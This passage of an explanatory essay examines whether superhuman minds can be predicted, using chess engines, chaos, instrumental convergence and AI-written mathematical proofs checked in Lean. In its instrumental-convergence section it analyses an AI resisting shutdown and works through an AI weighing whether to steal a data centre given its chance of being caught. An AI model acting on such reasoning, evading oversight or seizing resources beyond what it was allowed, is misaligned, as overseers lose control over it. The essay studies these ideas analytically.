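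Yampolskiy also cited Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a particular non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies regardless of how intelligent a program is, so it can't explain why a superhuman mind would be harder to predict than a spreadsheet.

Vinge's Principle depends on nobody knowing perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learnt the right replies will draw against any opponent, however intelligent, so superhuman play doesn't exist. The child may still fail to guess where a machine will start, because every opening square leads to a draw if both sides play well, but her wrong guess is harmless because that square would lead to a draw too. The example also refines the fourth step of the argument. If all the weaker player's wrong guesses were harmless, she could match her opponent by playing the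 moves she predicted, so at least some of those guesses must be worse moves than the ones her opponent makes.

The predictor must also work in the same time as the agent and without a machine's help. Computers have worked out the correct result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and a beginner who can look up those results will never throw away a winning endgame. A beginner with a second copy of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could predict Deep Blue's moves by letting the copy choose them. That wouldn't refute the argument, because the beginner could also use the copy to play as well as Deep Blue.

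### Running the program by hand

A commenter on Arbital's entry asked whether a person could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through its calculations on paper. A patient person could in principle, because the machine follows definite instructions that a person can also follow. The commenter wondered whether Deep Blue is better than people at chess or only faster, and doubted that the principle applies to it unless there is a time limit.

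Predicting Deep Blue's moves by hand would take far too long in practice. Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. A person who took one second over each position, without sleeping, would need more than 1,100 years to predict a single move. She could then play that move herself, so the objection doesn't refute the chess argument that anyone who can predict the moves can also make them. But it shows that the limit comes from a shortage of time and computing power, and that logic alone doesn't prevent exact prediction, so the principle should include the time limit.

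With enough patience, an equally able person could in principle think through everything that a weakly superhuman mind thought. If a strongly superhuman mind is a computer program, a patient person could work through its calculations too, but might reach the right answer without understanding any of it.

Even with unlimited patience, no one could write down a mind's future choices in advance, because those choices depend on what it observes, and much of that hasn't happened yet. Arbital's entry points out that even a designer has to approve a more intelligent successor without knowing exactly what it will sense, what state it will be in or what it will do. If Deep Blue's programmers had been able to foresee all its moves unaided, it would not have been a superhuman player.

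A weaker mind can still make good guesses about a smarter one's choices. A strong chess player who can safely capture a queen will usually do so, and a player in check may have only one legal move. Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance. The argument doesn't show how often a weaker mind must guess wrong, and such errors could be rare.

The limit on prediction also applies only where the agent is superior. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a modern chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. A superintelligence acting in the world would have no such boundary, or at least a much less obvious one.

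Unpredictability is also not a sign of intelligence, since dice are unpredictable. Yampolskiy quotes a passage about an AI whose strategies might surprise us because it searches among options people rarely consider, even though it is less competent than we are.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident of the outcome. Dice are also unpredictable, but they give us no such confidence about the result. Arbital illustrates the difference with an imaginary chess player named RandomBlue.

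Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue is a machine that picks its moves at random according to your probabilities, so if you gave a move a 10% chance, RandomBlue plays it one time in ten. In any given position, you are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as you are about Deep Blue's. Yet you expect Deep Blue to beat you and RandomBlue to lose. RandomBlue plays worse than you do, because you would always choose the best move you could see, and it chooses that move only some of the time.

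The difference lies in what each move implies about the rest of the game. The chance of a win is the sum, over all possible moves, of the chance of the move times the chance of winning after it:

P(win) = P(move A) × P(win after A) + P(move B) × P(win after B) + ...

Your list fixes only the chance of each move. The table gives invented figures for a position with three legal moves, leaving draws aside.

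| Move | Your probability, for either opponent | Chance that Deep Blue wins after it | Chance that RandomBlue wins after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, which looks best to you | 60% | 97% | 24% |
| B | 30% | 98% | 16% |
| C, which looks bad to you | 10% | 99% | 8% |
| Overall | | 97.5% | 20% |

The two right-hand columns run in opposite directions. Deep Blue picks the move it rates highest, so if it plays C, it must have rated C above A and B. You conclude that it has found something you missed and that your prospects are worse than you thought. If RandomBlue plays C, it has randomly picked a move that you had good reason to think poor, so you expect to win sooner.

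If you could calculate without limit, you would work out Deep Blue's move exactly. Your list would then give that move 100%, and RandomBlue would have to play it too, so the example would no longer distinguish the two opponents. It works only because your uncertainty about Deep Blue comes from a calculation you can't finish, while your uncertainty about RandomBlue comes from an actual random draw.

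Similarly, professional Go players watching DeepMind's program AlphaGo thought it was making mistakes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a discussion arguing that when AlphaGo plays a move you didn't expect, you should revise your opinion of the moves, not of the player. This is good advice about a program with a long record of winning but dangerous advice about an unknown one, because a single strange move from Deep Blue looks the same as one from RandomBlue. An observer can tell the two apart only by their record of results or by knowing how each chooses its moves.

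### One game in a trillion

A calculation shows how far apart the two kinds of prediction can be. Suppose a stronger opponent makes 40 moves in a game. You see the board before each one and guess the move correctly with probability 0.5, independently each time. On average you get 20 moves right, which is respectable. The chance of getting all 40 right is

0.5^40 ≈ 9 × 10^(−13),

or about one game in a trillion (10^12). Raising your accuracy to 90% a move would still give you a complete game only about once in 68 attempts.

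Now suppose the opponent's Elo rating is 800 points higher than yours. The standard formula gives the stronger player an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−800/400)) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99,

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. You can therefore be almost certain of the result while having practically no chance of foreseeing the game that leads to it.

The calculation simplifies real play. It treats guesses as independent, but a forced exchange may settle several moves at once, which would make complete games somewhat easier to predict. It also assumes a number of moves and a level of accuracy. These simplifications are far too small to account for the gap between 99% and one in a trillion.

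Your forecast that Deep Blue will win depends on knowing that the program selects its moves in order to win, and that it is good at it. Having only three possible results to choose from, instead of a vast number of possible moves, does not fully explain the forecast. RandomBlue's games also end in one of three ways, and you are just as unsure of its next move, yet you expect it to lose.

Even a simple device can produce a predictable result through actions that are hard to predict. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room next Tuesday without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat keeps the temperature predictable by responding to these conditions. A more intelligent agent can cope with a wider range of circumstances, and its individual actions are harder for anyone else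 to work out.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, argues that Vingean uncertainty is already visible in today's systems. It also uses the idea to explain why it is hard to describe concretely how a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would cause a catastrophe. Risk analysts face the same problem that Campbell raised for the novelist. A vague story about such an AI doesn't necessarily mean the danger is imaginary, but it isn't evidence for the danger either, since a story about an AI that was trying to help would be just as vague.

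### From hidden moves to hidden outcomes

Vinge's Principle shows that we will be unable to predict some of a superior mind's actions, but not that we will be unable to predict the outcomes. In chess, the greater a player's advantage over the opponent, the easier it is to predict who will win. To conclude that the future is "completely unknowable", as in the 1995 interview, Vinge must also assume that we do not know what the mind is trying to achieve.

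The rules of chess tell us what Deep Blue is after. Suppose instead that you thought it equally likely to be trying to win or trying to lose, and equally good at both. Its expected score would be 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so your forecast would be

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

You have lost all your confidence, although the program is as strong as before. Making it stronger would not help, because we can infer from an agent's skill that it will probably achieve its goals, but not what those goals are.

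The argument therefore depends on the premise that the smarter mind's goals are unknown, and that premise needs its own defence. People already use goals to predict machines. When an AI agent books the wrong flight, for example, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, recommends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having goals and beliefs.

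One way to learn an agent's goals is to look at the results of its past actions. If those results have something simple in common, Arbital suggests, we might guess that the agent is aiming for it and expect its future actions to have similar results. A person who had never heard of chess could work out, after seeing enough of Deep Blue's games, that it was trying to trap the enemy king.

But this method can fail when circumstances change, as *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) demonstrates with a mathematical example. It describes two models of the world that produce identical observations and in which the agent wants the same thing. Once someone intervenes and fixes one of the variables, however, the best decisions under the two models are opposite. An observer who has only seen the agent's past behaviour can't tell which model applies, so can't predict what the agent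 will do then.

Suppose an AI that recommends treatments has noticed that patients with a high reading on a blood test recover more often. It might believe that whatever raises the reading helps them, or that the reading is only a sign of good health. Either belief could lead to the same recommendations for years. If doctors then began to raise the reading artificially, one belief might lead the AI to stop another treatment and the other to continue it, even though its goal was known to be the patients' recovery. The premise of unknown goals should therefore be widened a little to include the mind's beliefs.

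We may also learn less than we would like from knowing the goal. Deep Blue could win in an enormous number of final positions, and a chess player rarely cares which one occurs, but people would care a great deal about how a superintelligence reached its goal. Yampolskiy notes that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world and thinks most of them would be unsafe, usually because of side effects. He adds that a goal may be as loose as "make the world better". Someone who knew that a machine would end a disease might still have no idea what else would change.

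We can confidently predict that Deep Blue will beat you because it is much stronger than you. If two equally strong programs play each other, each has an expected score of 0.5, and knowing that both are playing to win doesn't help predict the result. Similarly, a world with several superintelligences of similar ability and conflicting goals could be hard to forecast, even for someone who knew exactly what those goals were.

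## What could still be predicted about a world with superior minds

A forecast can be useful without being certain. Nielsen illustrated this in 1998 with the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be sure beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who followed the campaign could give Clinton a much better chance. In Nielsen's sense, we can predict an event if we have grounds for giving its possible outcomes unequal probabilities. By that standard, a "completely unknowable" future is one in which we have no reason to think any outcome more likely than any other. Nielsen found the idea of such a future ridiculous, because we can at least rule some outcomes out.

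### Limits that bind any mind

Nielsen started with physics. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so such signals are very probably impossible. The nearest star beyond the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so a superintelligence on Earth can't affect it in less than 4.2 years, though relativity doesn't help us predict whether it would want to.

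His second example was the no-cloning theorem. In 1982 physicists showed that quantum mechanics forbids any device that copies an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts known since the 1920s, which suggests that familiar theories may contain other limits nobody has noticed. If two people exchange a secret key as single photons, even a superintelligence can't copy the photons in transit, though it might still get the key by bribing one of the two people.

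Mathematics also sets limits. Nielsen cited Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of how its parts connect. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary program can solve every case in a manageable time as the descriptions get longer. Nielsen thought they had proved the same for quantum computers, but that remains unproven, though nearly all experts expect it to be true. We can predict from such a proof that a superintelligence won't have a fast, general method for the problem, but not that it will fail at the cases that matter in practice. Chess on boards of any size is provably hard in the same sense, yet a computer beat Kasparov on the standard board.

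Vinge once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure would be attainable after the singularity. He later conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would still be unattainable.

Limits of this kind may turn out to be wrong. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* asks what would have happened if people in the tenth century had used their understanding of the world to set an upper bound on twentieth-century technology. This worry applies more to physics than to mathematics, since a new discovery can overturn a physical theory but not a correct proof. However, relativity has passed more than a century of precise tests, which no tenth-century theory of nature had. The larger weakness is that these limits leave out most of what people want to know. Nielsen said he wasn't sure we could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

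### Pinball and the weather

Chaos also limits what a superior mind can foresee. In a chaotic system, small differences at the start grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated how quickly these differences grow for a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gaps between them are 5 cm.

Suppose the ball approaches a disk along a line that passes a distance b from the disk's centre. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. If our estimate of b is wrong by a small amount db, our estimate of the angle is wrong by dθ, where db = R cos θ dθ. The ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the error in its new direction is 2dθ. By the time it has crossed the gap, its position is wrong by at least 2L dθ. Since cos θ is never more than 1,

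new error ≥ (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error.

Start with an error the width of an atom, about 10^(−10) metres. After 12 bounces it has grown to

5^12 × 10^(−10) m ≈ 2.4 cm,

which is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre might miss altogether. At the same rate, two more bounces would make the error about 61 cm, wider than a pinball table. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from fixing the ball's position much more exactly without making its velocity less certain.

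More precise measurement extends the prediction only slightly. Someone who can measure the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict its path for about three bounces before the error reaches 2 cm. A mind that could measure a million times more precisely could predict fewer than nine more bounces.

The same mathematics applies to the weather. Heninger and Johnson (2023) say in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about 10 days, detailed simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. Human brains may be partly chaotic as well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching the original within about a second. This is harder to establish than the pinball result because researchers can seldom distinguish chaos from noise in recordings of a whole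 brain. AI Impacts also accepts that people are fairly predictable in many ways.

Chaos lets us rule out one kind of story about superintelligence. In AI Impacts' example, a machine says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which starts a chain of events that ends in factories capable of killing everyone. No mind could plan such a chain, because a chaotic system somewhere along it would make the next step unpredictable.

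We can't conclude that people would be safe from a machine with a simpler plan. *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would also apply to humans, who live among chaotic systems and still get things done. It adds that control can sometimes overcome chaos. For instance, rapid vibration can hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic. Heninger notes that professional pinball players do something similar when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that returns it to them. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expected a capable system to choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

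The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a more hopeful argument. They argued that intelligence is less of an advantage in pursuing long-term goals, because nobody can predict far ahead in detail, so people with narrow AI assistants might keep up with a superintelligence. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubted the conclusion. Leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma. People are also bad at many things that have nothing to do with chaos, so chaos limits a superior mind's foresight much more than its power.

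### The makers' values

We can learn from physics and mathematics what a superintelligence won't do. Bostrom thought we could work out much of what it would do from its goals. In 1998 he reasoned that people will create the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values. Its technology would then let it shape the world to fit those values, so to predict the distant future, we would need to know what its makers will care about.

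Bostrom suggested that only a few values may be plausible candidates, namely those that many of the most influential people are likely to hold at the time. Each defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what people with that value want. His "track hypothesis" was that once events start towards one of these states, they will inevitably reach it.

If the makers cared only about pleasure, for example, the hypothesis predicts that the superintelligence would rearrange the matter within its reach to produce as much pleasure as possible, but not what the arrangement would look like. Bostrom accepted that the arrangement could be very hard to calculate, and that we might be unable to imagine what living in such a world would feel like. In a more everyday example from Arbital, someone in the eleventh century might know that a householder wanted a cool house,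 but would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a way to get one.

The track hypothesis holds only if nobody makes a serious mistake. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might exist solely to turn the universe into park benches, but he couldn't see why anyone would choose to build one. He treated such an accident as the exception, whereas many later writers on AI safety, including Bostrom, consider it a central danger. If the chance of such a mistake is 30%, a forecast based on the makers' values applies at most 70% of the time.

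Even without a mistake, the hypothesis assumes that the makers' values specify something to maximise, which most people's values don't. Parents who want a good life for their children would be satisfied with much less than the best life physically possible, and influential people who disagree might settle on a compromise that maximises nothing. The hypothesis works best for makers with a single, simple aim, which few people have.

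### Different goals, similar means

Some predictions might not require knowing an AI's goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and keep their goals from changing, because these help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom developed the idea as instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

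He had already made a prediction of this type in 1998, when he expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He therefore rejected Vinge's suggestion that we see no aliens because advanced civilisations are too strange for us to interact with. Even very strange civilisations would presumably have a use for matter and energy.

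Arbital describes what an AI would need before it had a reason to resist being switched off. It would have to know that it runs on a computer with an off-switch, and that its goals are less likely to be achieved if someone uses the switch. It would also have to choose its actions by their consequences, across many subjects. Arbital adds that other things must be equal.

We can predict some of a chess program's behavior without knowing whether it is trying to win or lose. More thinking time helps with either goal, so we can predict that it will use the time available. But we can't predict that it will try to stay switched on, because if switching it off counts as a forfeit, that would achieve the goal of losing.

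A useful means can also be too risky. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of reaching its goal with the computers it has, and a 95% chance if it steals a data centre without being caught. If people have a 10% chance of catching it and shutting it down, stealing reduces its overall chance to 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%, so it does better by leaving the data centre alone. If the risk is only 1%, stealing raises its chance to about 94%. The prediction therefore depends on the risk of being caught, even when the AI's goal and the value of the computers stay the same.

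Recent criticism of the thesis concerns how much it predicts. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that they would favour choices that leave less to chance, keep their desires intact and give them more choices later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the thesis gives at best weak support to fears that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney found some truth in the claim that they will, but pointed out that we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He thought the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost complete power, which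 fits the data-centre example, where theft becomes worthwhile once the risk is low.

Instrumental convergence therefore gives us reason to expect certain kinds of behaviour from a capable planner, with exceptions that depend on its goals and situation. We can rarely use it to predict the particular act. Arbital warns that if a powerful planner's makers forbid one such strategy, the planner is likely to find the nearest one they didn't forbid.

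### Scarcity and selection

Economists often predict what a market will do without knowing what any one buyer is thinking. Bostrom expected some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences to be predictable in this way, although he suspected there might not be several of them. Hanson relied on competition much more. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he argued that if anyone could cheaply copy an uploaded worker, wages would fall towards the cost of running a copy. If an upload costs $1 an hour to run and employers pay $5, making more copies is profitable until the wage is close to $1. We can't work out from this argument what the uploads would be making.

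By 1998 Hanson thought that a wider variety of minds, including fast uploads that modified themselves, would probably begin to appear within a century. He also expected spurts of economic growth, as uploads made the easiest improvements first and no longer had to reproduce at a biological pace.

Selection can make longer-term forecasts possible. Suppose two equally large groups of agents differ only in how much they reinvest, and one grows by 10% in each period and the other by 11%. After 500 periods, the second group is (1.11/1.10)^500 ≈ 92 times as large as the first and makes up about 99% of the total. Even if we know nothing else about the agents, we can predict that most of them will then belong to the group that reinvests more, though not what any one of them will do next.

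Yudkowsky doubted in 1998 that this kind of reasoning would still hold after the singularity. He asked whether there would still be conflicting goals, limited resources or even more than one agent. The doubt about resources is the easiest to answer, because nothing travels faster than light, so only a finite amount of matter can be within reach by any given date. His other two doubts are more serious. A single superintelligence that stopped rivals from arising would still face scarcity, but it would have no competitors, so predictions would again depend on its goals. Competition also has to last long enough for selection to work, and 500 periods of undisturbed growth is a lot to assume.

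### Fog or wall

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now even empires spanning a few planets seemed to belong to a world after humans. Hanson combined this phrase with "completely unknowable" from the 1995 interview and asked Vinge to disavow the combined claim. He argued that our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a wall, and that new kinds of minds might thicken the fog somewhat. He added that Vinge clearly didn't believe in the wall either, since Vinge liked to use present-day ideas about minds to think about what lay beyond it.

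Weather forecasting shows how the two pictures can fit together. A forecast of rain for a particular afternoon is worthless more than about 10 days ahead, but we still know that July in London will be warmer than January. One question about a system can hit a wall while another gradually becomes harder to answer. The same is likely true of a world with superior minds. We can be sure that they won't travel faster than light and fairly confident that competing ones will face scarcity, but we can't describe what they will build. Hanson's fog is the better image for this, although "as usual" is too reassuring, because forecasters have never before had to allow for actors whose goals might have nothing in common with ours.

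Vinge's milder wording largely settled this part of the dispute. Hanson found it hard to object to, and wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable".

Hanson also objected to the effect the word "singularity" had on people, a complaint he borrowed from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of technology. Sandberg had distinguished three meanings of the word: a transformation into something more than human and unknowable, the point where progress begins to slow down, and a prediction horizon. He considered the transformation the most dangerous version, because discussions of it often end with the claim that nobody can predict anything, much as a believer might end one with the will of God. He thought it also made people feel helpless. Hanson said that many of Vinge's fans regularly scolded anyone who tried to analyse what came afterwards, and he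 asked Vinge to rebuke them.

### Whether preparation has a point

Bostrom had a practical objection to total unpredictability. If we can't know anything about the world after the singularity, we have no way to anticipate the effects of what we do now, and so no reason to try to make it turn out well. A precaution is worth its cost only if

P(good outcome, with the precaution) > P(good outcome, without it).

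If the future is completely unknowable, we have no grounds for believing this about any precaution, however cheap.

Nobody can consistently hold that the future is completely unknowable and also urge people to prepare for it. Vinge came close to doing both, since he thought people could influence the conditions from which the singularity would start. This doesn't prove that the future is predictable, because the claim that it is unknowable could be discouraging and still be true.

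Preparing for a world with superior minds requires much less knowledge than describing it, because we only need to know that one course of action is somewhat safer than another. A precaution that raised the chance of a good outcome from 40% to 41% could be worth an enormous expense, even if we had almost no idea what the good outcome would look like.

Vinge's intuition was that superhumans would be unknowable, but he told Hanson that he enjoyed speculating about them, and that in a soft takeoff "it is a matter of life and death that we do so". Presumably he meant that a slow transition would give people time to use what they had worked out. But a hard takeoff is a stronger reason to think ahead, because people would have no time to correct their mistakes once it began. This argument would fail only if nothing people did beforehand made a difference, and Vinge's comparison with an avalanche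 implies that their actions could.

Vinge imagined a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win for good. As each spied on the other with better and better technology, the race would shrink to a few final hours in which both took very large risks. Vinge thought this might cause human extinction. His forecast depends on what frightened governments would do just before a superintelligence existed, so he could make it without knowing how one would think.

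## How well people can follow machines that already surpass them

Chess programs have been stronger than every human player since about 2005, and in 2026 AI systems began to produce mathematical proofs that specialists struggle to read. In these narrow fields, researchers can observe how well people follow a mind that surpasses them. Following it can mean four different things:

- predicting its choice in advance
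- recognising that a choice is good after seeing it
- learning the idea behind the choice well enough to use it elsewhere
- checking that the result is correct

People can often check an answer without being able to find it themselves or understand how someone else found it. Anyone who can multiply can check that 83 × 89 = 7,387, but most people would take a while to find the two factors from the product alone. Checking the multiplication also teaches them nothing about how someone else found the factors quickly.

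### Predicting an engine's moves

Vinge's Principle implies that a weaker player will sometimes guess a stronger one's move wrongly, but it doesn't imply how often. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) provides some useful figures, although the project's aim was to build a program that would play like a person. The paper reports how often existing chess engines chose the same move as people did.

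Maia is a neural network that predicts what move a person would play in chess. Its developers took games from Lichess, a free chess website, and sorted them by the players' ratings, from 1100 to 1900. They excluded the opening moves and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, which left about 500,000 positions at each of nine levels. They also trained a separate version of Maia for each level on 12 million human games.

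The table shows how often various players and programs chose the same move as two strong chess engines, Leela and Stockfish. The figure for random moves is a rough estimate based on *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a paper on human-machine chess teams, which puts the average number of available moves at over 30.

| Who or what chose the move | Same move as Leela | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
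| Random choice | about 3% | about 3% |
| A very early version of Leela | 28% | 23% |
| People rated about 1900 | 46% | 41% |
| Maia, trained on players rated about 1900 | 63% | 46% |
| The other engine | 47% | 47% |

The people in these games were choosing their own moves, not guessing an engine's. But a player who thought she knew a stronger player's move would normally play it, so her move is a fair stand-in for her guess. Maia probably does better than individual players because it picks the move it rates most likely at that level, which filters out individual mistakes. It also uses the same kind of neural network as Leela, which may explain why it matches Leela's moves more often than Stockfish's.

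Much of the agreement between people and engines comes from easy positions. Even the early version of Leela, which played very badly, chose the same move as the strong version 28% of the time. People and engines also agreed more often when one move was much better than the rest, as when a player has to recapture a piece.

The most surprising result, in the last row, is that Stockfish, searching only 15 half-moves ahead, matched Leela's moves about as often as a good amateur did. Stockfish was still playing far better than the amateur, so the match rate is a poor measure of how far a player is outclassed. Many positions offer several good moves, so a player can miss Leela's move and still choose one that is just as good. A better measure would be how much worse the guessed move is than Leela's.

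Weaker players can also be hard for stronger ones to predict. Neither Stockfish nor Leela matched human moves more than 46% of the time, and even Maia, which McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg designed to predict human moves, reached only about 53%. Some of the difficulty in predicting a superior mind may therefore come from its being different from ours, and would remain if the two minds were equally able.

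Small errors still add up over a whole game. If Maia's 63% accuracy applied independently to each of 40 moves, it would predict all of Leela's moves in about one game in 100 million. At 50% accuracy, it would do so in about one in a trillion, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

People also tend to overlook certain good chess moves, which *Modeling the Centaur* describes as "invisible moves", because of habits such as favouring captures and checks. Maia has learned the same preference from human games. An engine is therefore likely to surprise people most with quiet moves, and the moves in an experiment with some of the world's best players were often of this kind.

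### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a preprint that later appeared in *PNAS*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether people could learn ideas that the program had discovered but human players had not.

The researchers looked for these ideas in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes when it evaluates a position. They treated a concept as a direction in this space of numbers, and searched for the simplest directions that went with particular kinds of plan. They kept a concept only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if another AI program that didn't know it could learn it from examples. They then found chess positions that illustrated each concept and used those positions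 as puzzles.

Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each first attempted a set of puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main line of play it had calculated. After that, they attempted new puzzles illustrating the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
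|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |
| All four | 25% (13 of 52) | 46% (24 of 52) |

Schut and colleagues reported percentages, which can be converted to counts because each player got four puzzles per concept. All four grandmasters improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. If every answer were independent and every puzzle equally hard, chance would produce an overall gain this large only a few times in a hundred.

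The puzzles were not equally hard, though, and no comparison group solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may have learned the concepts, or just that the answer was usually a strange move. The experiment is good evidence that grandmasters can get better at finding AlphaZero's moves after very little teaching, but weaker evidence about what they learned.

The results also don't measure how many of AlphaZero's ideas people could learn, because the researchers discarded any concept that another program couldn't learn from examples. They concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That is probably true of the concepts they tested, but they would have discarded any idea too complicated to teach before the grandmasters saw it.

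### Recognising a good move

The grandmasters' comments give some evidence that people can recognize a machine's good idea after missing it themselves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, to tempt an enemy pawn forward, and then brought it back. After seeing the calculation, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained why the advanced pawn was a weakness.

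The players were less reliable when they had to judge a move without AlphaZero's calculation. In the final test, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. One player rejected a pawn advance because the opponent seemed to have a good reply with a rook, but AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed on its new square.

The players' praise is also weaker evidence because they knew which move was AlphaZero's. A better test would show them its move beside a plausible but inferior one, without saying which was which.

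Arbital calls a mind strongly uncontainable when it can win using facts we don't know, so that we wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if we saw it beforehand. But people in the eleventh century who saw no point in the sketch of an air conditioner would change their minds if they felt the machine cooling a room. AlphaZero's calculated lines may have had a similar effect on the grandmasters by showing them what the strange move achieved.

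### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides a much larger sample. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman Go programs followed over the next year. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman program to grade more than 5.8 million decisions professionals made in games between 1950 and 2021. They found that these decisions improved significantly after the superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more new kinds of move, which the researchers thought might explain part of the improvement.

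This shows that people as a group can benefit from a stronger player, but not how much of the benefit came from understanding it. A professional who memorised a program's opening moves would score better without understanding the reasons for them. The grades also came from a program, so a player who only copied a similar program's habits would appear to have improved.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), an earlier study of Go, found that people seemed to make better decisions after they could observe an AI's reasoning. This bears on the difference between copying an AI and understanding it, and it fits the chess experiment, in which the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's calculations as well as its moves.

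### Checking proofs that nobody could have found

In mathematics, people can sometimes be sure that a superior reasoner is right without following its reasoning. A fully formal proof consists of small steps, each of which must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Mathematicians can write such a proof in Lean, a programming language, and have a computer check every step without anyone needing to understand why the proof works.

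Lean also lets an author leave a gap in a proof and mark it with the word "sorry", so readers can search for missing steps. Quartz (2026) reported that the ten proofs OpenAI released in August 2026 contained no such gaps.

A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what it should. Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but writes "two odd numbers" by mistake. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement, which is true because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The statement of a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof, so a specialist can often check it even when the proof is unreadable.

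OpenAI provided a large test of this method on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They covered 372 groups of related results. The company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean.

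For these results, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the formal statements match the original problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026), four days after the release, that nobody had yet confirmed this. The other 58% need human readers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of them to be correct or repairable but thought some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

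Human readers have had trouble with the manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told journalists that he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him. The Conversation's *Matematicalipse* describes a senior mathematician who couldn't follow the collection's solution to one of his favourite problems.

#### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

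A proof can pass Lean's check and still leave the accompanying paper in doubt, as an earlier case shows. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. OpenAI released a written proof and a Lean version together.

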